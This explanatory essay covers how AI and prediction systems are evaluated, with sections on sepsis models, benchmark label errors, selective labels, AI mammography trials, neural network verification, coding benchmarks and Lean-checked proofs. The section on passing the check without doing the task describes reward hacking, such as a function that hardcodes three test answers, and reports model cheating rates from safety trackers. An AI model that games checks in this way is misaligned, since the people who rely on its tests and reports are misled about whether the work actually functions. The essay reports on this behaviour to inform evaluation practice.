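The share of a model's sepsis alarms that are right depends partly on how common sepsis is among the patients it screens. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) includes results from Oregon Health & Science University and MetroHealth in Cleveland, with the alarm threshold at each set so that Epic's newer model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model raised a false alarm for 12% of the patients without sepsis in Oregon and only 4% in Cleveland. Yet 26% of its alarms were right in Oregon and only 20% in Cleveland, because 6.4% of the Oregon patients had sepsis, compared with 1.8% of the Cleveland patients. If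 the model performed as it did in Cleveland in a population where one person in 1,000 had sepsis, about 1.5% of its alarms would be right.

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more cases. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC ignores how common the condition is, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

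### A sepsis model away from home

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model in an information sheet, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, which hospitals fill in differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Scoring a model against such records rewards it for agreeing with doctors who have already noticed the problem. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded alarms that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, since the two sides had measured different things. But hospitals want warnings that their doctors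 don't already have, and of all the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUROCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version learns from each hospital's own records and from a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, in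 line with Epic's own figures, and the old version's was 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

The new version is clearly better, but several features of the study make its results look stronger. The researchers counted cases by the Sepsis-3 definition, which was used to train the new version but not the old one. That definition also requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can help the patient meet the definition and the alarm count as correct. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. The study also excluded patients who met the definition in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the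 model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The results also do not transfer from one site to another. The score at which the model detected 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alarms than it expected. Each hospital therefore has to run its own validation study, which requires a reliable record of which of its patients had sepsis.

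### When the recorded answer is wrong

People also mislabel things that are easier to define than sepsis, such as photographs of dogs. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used collections of test images, texts and sounds. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they had a model predict each label without having learned from that example, and used a statistical method to flag the labels that the predictions contradicted most strongly. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged label separately. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

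The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors, and the ten collections had an average label error rate of at least 3.3%. Rates for individual collections ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that matched the model's predictions. The workers' confirmations are also uncertain, since Northcutt and colleagues found a few cases in which all five workers agreed on a wrong correction.

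Workers who checked the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rejected 2,916 of 50,000. They agreed on a better label for 1,428 of these. The remaining photographs showed both suggested objects or neither, or the workers disagreed about them. If the 1,428 corrections are right, a system that named every object correctly would score at most about 97% against the original labels, and a system that scored 98% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes.

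Large models do in fact reproduce them. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Labelling errors follow patterns, such as confusing two similar animals, and a larger model is better at learning the pattern. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet as a whole, because the errors were too few. But a modest increase would have been enough. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, would overtake its larger relative ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%. Companies' own data are often messier than ImageNet, so a company that trusts its labels may choose the worse model. (Answer keys for language-model benchmarks contain errors too.)

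### When nobody sees the outcome

For some decisions the right answer never comes to light. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant would have stayed out of trouble before trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes it as

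Y = D × Y\*,

where Y\* is 1 if the applicant would default given a loan, D is 1 if they get one, and Y is what the record shows. For everyone the bank turns away, Y is 0, which looks the same as a repaid loan.

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers default. The default rate is 5% among borrowers, but among all applicants it could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 43%, if none of them would have. If a new model recommends lending to 100 of the refused applicants, the bank cannot tell from its records how many of them would have repaid.

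Analysts can use borrowers with similar files to estimate whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but only if the files contain everything that influenced the decision. A judge who detains one of two defendants with identical records may have noticed something in the courtroom, so the detained defendant may well be the riskier one. An analyst who assumes that they are alike will underestimate the risk of releasing people whom judges have detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same problem affects any decision that screens people in or out, not only those in criminal justice. The sepsis studies have a similar problem, since a patient whom no doctor treats for infection cannot count as a case under Sepsis-3.

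One way around the problem is to compare judges who differ in leniency. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called contraction, which relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss their trial, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 14 miss theirs. A model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and selects the ten riskiest for detention. If seven of those ten missed their trial, the remaining 80 include 11 who did, compared with the stricter judge's 14. The model has therefore done better at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only outcomes that the court observed. Studies of this kind have found that algorithms can outperform some judges. The method cannot evaluate a model that would release any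 of the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

More general statistical methods need assumptions too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results if the recorded data account for who was selected and every kind of case had some chance of selection. If the decision-maker knew more than the records show, the paper gives only a range of possible values, and only for certain ways of weighing errors. A bank can also get the missing information by lending to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, but a court has much less room to experiment with release.

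### When the answer takes years

A weather service that forecasts rain for Thursday can score the forecast on Friday. Within a year it has thousands of scored forecasts, and it can correct its model if the forecasts start to get worse. Cancer screening gives feedback far more slowly. If a radiologist finds a suspicious spot on a breast X-ray (a mammogram), further tests soon show whether it is cancer. If the radiologist finds nothing, a missed tumour may come to light only when it causes symptoms. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, an interval cancer. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that most research on AI in medical imaging has avoided the wait by using old images from patients whose diagnosis was already known. Such studies show whether a system can find the disease in those images, but not what happens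 to patients when doctors use it.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is the usual practice. In the other group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI, not the software alone. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so the researchers had to wait for these cases to appear.

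An interim analysis came out in 2023, covering the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it 5.1. Nobody could yet count the cancers that both groups had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did so in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published nearly five years after the first woman joined. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts behind their percentages:

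| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin. Telegraph India reported a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI lowers the rate. The interval is wide despite more than 100,000 participants because its width depends on the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175. A trial would need between five and six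 times as many women for the interval around a ratio of 0.88 to exclude 1.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity just as much as finding a deadly one. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also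 reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The results are good evidence that Swedish clinics can save this work without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that women will be healthier for it. It would take longer still to learn whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

Even with a specificity of 98.5%, the software and radiologists together wrongly flagged about 790 of the 52,600 women without cancer. They found 338 cancers, so roughly 30% of their alarms were right. As with sepsis, the figures apply only to the place where they were measured. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company in India, told the press that the results would be hard to repeat there because India has no national screening programme and image quality varies greatly between hospitals. England began its own trial in November 2026 and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years,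 according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Checks that need no recorded answer

When reference answers are wrong, missing or years away, a tester can still use metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs, as Terragni's group did with language models. The textbook example is a program that computes the sine function to 100 digits. A tester who has no table of such values can't tell whether the result for x = 1.234 is right. But sin(π − x) = sin x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

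Agreement proves much less, because a faulty program that returned 2 sin x would also pass this test. A second relation, sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³ x, would reveal the fault, but a program that always returned zero would pass both tests.

Anyone testing an image system has to decide which changes to an image should not affect the answer. A classifier should still label a chair as a chair after the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. If a chest X-ray is mirrored, however, a detector that reported a collapsed lung on the left should now report it on the right. A detector might fail this test only because the mirrored heart is on the wrong side, which is rare in practice, so the tester must judge whether the failure matters.

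A tester can try only some of the possible changes to an input. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up or down by one step of brightness or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants. Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to cover all of them at once.

### What a proof about a neural network establishes

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. For one input x and a small distance ε, it requires that

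label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

The network's label stays the same however someone alters the image, as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Most verification programs track ranges of values through the network. Suppose that an image can become darker or brighter by an amount x between −1 and 1. The network computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the score of its top label exceeds the runner-up's by m = 1.5 − a − b. The label doesn't change as long as m stays above zero. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to rule out a change of label, because it assumes that a and b can both be 1 at the same time, which can't happen. The program then splits the range of x in two. If x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and m is at least 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, a is zero and m is again at least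 0.5. These cases cover every x, so the label never changes. Real networks have thousands of units like a and b, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of cases, which is why verification can take days.

The proof covers only x and its close neighbours, not other photographs, even of the same cat from another side. It does not show that the label is right, since a network can consistently label a cat as a dog. To account for correctness, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network gives the recorded label and provably keeps it under small changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two brightness steps out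 of 255. A similar network trained for changes of up to eight steps labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Both measures still depend on the labels in the test set.

Proofs can establish more when a system has few inputs. One set of problems in the competition concerns controllers for machines whose state can be described with two to six numbers. The property has to hold for every state within fixed limits, not just near a few examples. If those limits cover all the states the machine can reach, and the model of its motion is accurate, such a proof is close to a guarantee of safe behaviour. An image classifier has no comparable specification, because nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show a cat.

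The competition's main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, and each problem had a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its makers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, settled 3,108. The problems come from researchers in the field, and the competing teams vote on which to include, so the 94% can't be taken as an estimate of how often verification would succeed on an ordinary commercial network. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but only 18 problems involved it, and some of those allowed just one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two purely transformer-based image classifiers in the contest had fewer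 than 80,000 parameters each and labelled only about 60% of images correctly.

Verification programs have bugs, and their counterexamples are easier to check than their proofs. If a program reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it and see whether the label changes. If a program reports a proof, they usually have no independent answer to compare it with, and learn of a mistake only when another program finds a valid counterexample. Under these rules, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. A false proof that no other program refutes would still earn full points. To catch some of these false proofs, the designers of two sets of problems fixed the answers in advance, and included counterexamples hidden where the usual searches fail. Ladner and colleagues state a longer-term aim of requiring each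 program to supply its proof in a form that others can check.

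## Tests and formal proofs for generated code and mathematics

Computers can check code and mathematics more thoroughly than most other kinds of generated output. A tester can run a program and compare its results with the correct ones, and a proof checker can verify each step of a mathematical argument. Both methods compare the output with a specification that somebody wrote, which may not match what they wanted.

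### A function that passes its tests

Suppose that a developer asks a language model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The developer tries the function on [3, 7, 5], [4] and [2, 9, 9] and gets 7, 4 and 9, as expected. But for [−3, −1] it returns 0, which is not in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number exceeds it.

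Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run at least once during testing. Here, testing the list [3, 7, 5] alone runs every line. A stricter measure, branch coverage, requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once. The same list achieves that too, since 7 is greater than 3 and 5 is less than 7. The tests therefore have 100% coverage by both measures, yet the function is wrong for every list of negative numbers. Coverage can reveal untested code, but it can't show that the code is correct, because a line may work for one value and fail for another.

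Testing every input is seldom practical. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Random tests quickly find faults that affect many inputs, but they can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share q of the inputs, then n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Finding a fault that affects one input in 1,000 with 95% probability therefore takes about 3,000 tests. Freivalds' test for matrix products needs far fewer random trials, but it relies on the algebra of matrices, and most programs have no similar structure to exploit.

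Tests can also fail correct code. The developer's request did not mention empty lists, but suppose one of the tests requires an empty list to produce the error message "no numbers given". A function that reports "the list is empty" fails this test, although it does everything the developer asked for. A set of tests can be strict enough to cause false rejections like this one and still be too weak to prevent false acceptances.

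### Would the project accept the code?

AI companies long measured the coding skill of their models with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests used to check it. The patch passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the project's older tests still do.

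In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether the projects would accept such patches. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted at the time. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from a model.

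The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as the highest rate achievable and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 tasks out of 100 and maintainers would accept 25 of its patches, its adjusted rate is 25/0.68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below its test score. Across the five models, the average gap was about 24 points, or 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

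The maintainers rejected each patch mainly because it did not fix the reported problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style is a good reason to reject a patch, but some of these patches still did what the task asked, so the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests accepted wrong code. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in style.

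METR gives substantial caveats. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review, and METR thinks that better prompting could remove many of the faults. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. Maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time. Models released since the study may do better. METR suggests that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance may partly explain why AI tools slowed developers down in its earlier study.

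The maintainers' own verdicts also vary, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Many of the rejections were over small matters, and the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR applied that lower bar to the models as well, their scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Tests that are too strict or too weak

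METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. With so few tasks checked, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%.

Wrongful rejections were much more common among the hardest tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

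In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. One task asked for a change that would let the tool pyreverse read Python type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so any patch that gave this function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work the task didn't ask for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

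The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and those are likely to have more unfair tests. That percentage amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The share for the whole benchmark is at least 16% and could be higher, because the auditors did not examine the other 362 tasks.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer before. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then tested models from three companies and found that each could sometimes reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Memorized patches may well be correct, but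 a high score based on them is poor evidence of how the model will handle a new bug.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents under a researcher's supervision judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates from these figures that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

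Meanwhile the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix, or the tests may have been too weak to catch its mistakes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two groups. Weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because an overly strict test makes a correct patch fail, while a weak test shows no sign of a fault until somebody recognises that a patch that passed is wrong.

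The two kinds of fault push a benchmark score in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A model could also pass the three tests of `largest` by writing a function that recognises the three lists and returns 7, 4 and 9. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training rewards a model for passing a check and the model may learn to pass it without doing the task. This is a more serious problem than an ordinary bug, because passing the tests is then no evidence that the function works on other inputs.

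In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave as agents. Its test for reward hacking has 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It adds that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but is also developing safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

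Even the lowest of these rates matters if opportunities to cheat are common. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on it, and the next most honest model 39%. The rates on both tests depend heavily on the scenarios, so neither measures how often a model cheats in ordinary work, but both show that some widely used models will often exploit a weak check. A tester can catch the crudest tricks, such as a function with three stored answers, by running tests that the model has not seen.

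### How Lean checks a proof

A test tries some of the inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. A formal proof is written so that a small program can check every step. In Lean, the best-known language for writing such proofs, this program is called the kernel. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013.

In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair consisting of a proof of p and a proof of q. The statement "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true" can therefore be proved with a recipe that takes any such pair and returns it with the halves swapped. The kernel checks that the new first half is a proof of q and the new second half is a proof of p, so the new pair proves "q and p". If the recipe didn't swap the halves, the first half would be a proof of p instead of q, and the kernel would reject the recipe.

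A long proof consists of a huge number of steps as simple as this one. People and AI models rarely write them all out. They give Lean commands, and other parts of the software search for the steps. In *Lean*, the notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Mistakes that the AI model or the search program makes along the way don't matter, because the kernel checks the finished proof. Whether the proof passes depends only on whether its steps are valid, not on how well it is written.

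The kernel may have bugs. In 2026 somebody announced a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean had accepted. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.) The disproof relied on a bug and failed once Lean's developers fixed it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Separate programs could still share a flaw in the rules they apply. Two of the newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the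 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An author can also mislead people without any bug. Lean lets users add axioms, statements it accepts without proof, and skip part of a proof with `sorry`. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for anyone who announces a proof, therefore tells readers to have Lean list the axioms behind the theorem. The list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms.

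Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most purposes. In *Spektrum*'s *Beweisprüfer und KI* (August 2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks. Formal proofs are also longer than human ones, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions a measure of this, the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human proof. AI has sharply reduced the labour, though not necessarily the length. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about 13 million lines.

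### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose that somebody claims there are infinitely many even prime numbers. This is false, since 2 is the only one. An accurate formal version would be:

For every whole number n ≥ 0, there is a whole number p ≥ 0 such that p > n **and** p is an even prime.

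Lean would never accept a proof of that. But the author might write this instead:

For every whole number n ≥ 0, there is a whole number p ≥ 0 such that **if** p > n, then p is an even prime.

The version with "if" is true and can be proved in one line by choosing p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the condition is never met, and the statement holds whatever follows the condition. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted a theorem named `infinitely_many_even_primes` would wrongly conclude that there are infinitely many even primes.

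Specifications of programs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer wants to prove that `largest` works and specifies that the result must be at least as large as every number in the list. The faulty function meets this specification. For [−3, −1] it returns 0, which is larger than both numbers. A proof checker would accept a proof that the function meets the specification for every possible list, so a check far more thorough than any set of tests would miss the bug. If the developer adds that the result must be one of the numbers in the list, the function can't be proved to meet the specification, and trying to prove it will expose the bug. The developer also has to decide what should happen with an empty list, because no result can be in it.

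The Lean community similarly warns that anyone can prove a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Users can also redefine the whole numbers or their operations so that a trivial theorem looks like a famous one. In an online discussion of such tricks, Rute and Hernández (2025) distinguish proofs that exploit the software from proofs of a statement other than the one claimed.

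SafeVerify, a tool listed in the Lean package index Reservoir, can help with part of this. It takes a reference file containing the agreed statements and checks whether a submitted file proves exactly those. Somebody still has to confirm that the reference file is right. The Lean community recommends that people writing proofs use the statements in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib's maintainers have compared its versions of several famous conjectures with the originals. If Mathlib doesn't state a theorem, a Lean expert has to compare the formal statement with the original.

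### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this division of labour came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function ζ, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The function's zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page announcement but no paper setting out the argument. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

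Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, publicly documented his own checks of the proof. HeadTopics reports that he compiled every file without errors and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He also ran checkers that other programmers had developed independently of Lean's kernel. One, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five passed only after he raised its limit on the number of steps. Alpöge and Claude had spent about six weeks on the proof, so this is an extreme case of a proof being easier to check than to produce.

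Other precautions guarded against tampering. Mint reports that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere with them. According to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, an independent rebuild on an isolated computer reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of this export exactly.

None of this would have helped if the formal statement had been wrong, but people had written that statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalised the zeta function and the hypothesis for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland also examined whether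 the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a mistake in the formal statement.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof can be wrong only if every checker has an unnoticed bug. That follows as long as the formal statement is right, and few statements in mathematics have been read by so many experts. The statement is also far shorter than the proof. A person can read it in a minute, but they also need to trust Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers.

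The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof exceedingly likely to be correct but added that no human understood it yet, ENTER.CO reports. Alpöge has acknowledged that parts of it lie outside his expertise. He predicted in the announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that others would simplify the proof enormously. Soon after, on 25 November, a team at Anthropic released a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since published an outline of the shortened proof and a guide to the original.

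A weaker result from earlier in the autumn suggests how far such simplification can go. OpenAI published a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros to a strip instead of a line. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł reported that he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante.

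Understanding a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to the evidence that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also value understanding for other reasons. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of values for the field, says that proofs provide understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty. A reader who follows an argument can see which of its ideas might solve other problems. The economist Campante, writing about an earlier AI proof, argues that experts who can explain such work may become more valuable for this reason. He also treats the difficulty of understanding a proof as a reason to doubt its validity, but a proof written in Lean can be checked even if nobody understands it.

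### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, among other things, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. To solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematicians must prove that the quantum version of the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved existence. The model had written the proof in ordinary mathematical prose on 9 September, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October. It had held back the result until then because the proof was long and complex, according to its announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

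Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, this problem needed an expert review of the formal statement that came with the proof. OpenAI convened a committee of five physicists, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. The committee confirmed the meaning of the result and relied on the kernel to confirm the steps.

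Their approval did not end the argument over what OpenAI had proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit points out that the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of "weak existence" by compactness unless they also establish properties of the limit. Such a proof constructs a series of approximations to the theory and shows that some of them converge to a limit, but it may reveal little about the limit itself. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and therefore does not solve half of the prize problem, although press reports had suggested that it did.

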